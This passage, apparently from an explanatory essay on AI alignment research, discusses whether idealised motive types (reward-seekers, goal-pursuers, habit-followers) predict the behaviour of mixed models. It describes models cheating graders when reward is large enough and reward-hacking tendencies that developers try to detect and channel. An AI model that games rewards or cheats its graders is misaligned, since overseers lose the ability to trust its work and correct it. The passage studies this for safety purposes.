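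The push towards a single goal is strongest when habits keep failing in new situations, and it disappears once a collection of habits earns full reward in every episode. Varied training should therefore move models further towards a single goal than narrow training does, as *Physics of RL* also predicts. The essay's argument doesn't show what that goal would be. A saint with a sufficiently general goal would also need no correction, except where the grader rewards something else.

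Most large models probably fall between these extremes. Their developers train them in many environments, but not for long enough to remove every habit, so a model may pursue goals in some kinds of task and follow habits in others.

### Are the pure types still useful?

Carlsmith expects his analysis of pure models to apply roughly to the corresponding part of a mixed one. If a model partly wants reward and partly wants to help, a large enough reward should still tempt it to cheat, and a better grader should still improve its work. Redwood Research doubts that AIs will end up with clear-cut versions of the motives it describes, but thinks much of its analysis depends little on whether they do. Many practical decisions also involve only part of a model's motives. For instance, to decide whether a model can safely grade its own work, a developer needs to know how strongly it responds to reward.

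The types are least useful for predicting a model's behaviour when it is unclear how strong its motives are or in which contexts they operate. The model that liked gold could not be told apart from a reward-seeker until cupcakes became cheap. A developer who had classified it as a reward-seeker would then have predicted the wrong choice, and could not have worked out from the earlier test where its choice would change. Similarly, someone who tested Alice only on questions labelled A would conclude that the model always tries to answer, and would be wrong about every question labelled B.

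A label can also make a model seem safer than the evidence supports, as it did for people who found it reassuring to call the late o3 checkpoint a reward-seeker. Since some models may not fit the existing classes cleanly enough for the usual safeguards to work, *A Toy Environment* recommends research on what to do when developers cannot tell which kind they have. One suggestion is to push mixed models towards a type that developers know how to detect and control. Spillway design would be one way to try this, because it aims to gather a model's scattered hacking tendencies into a single desire that developers can recognise and satisfy.
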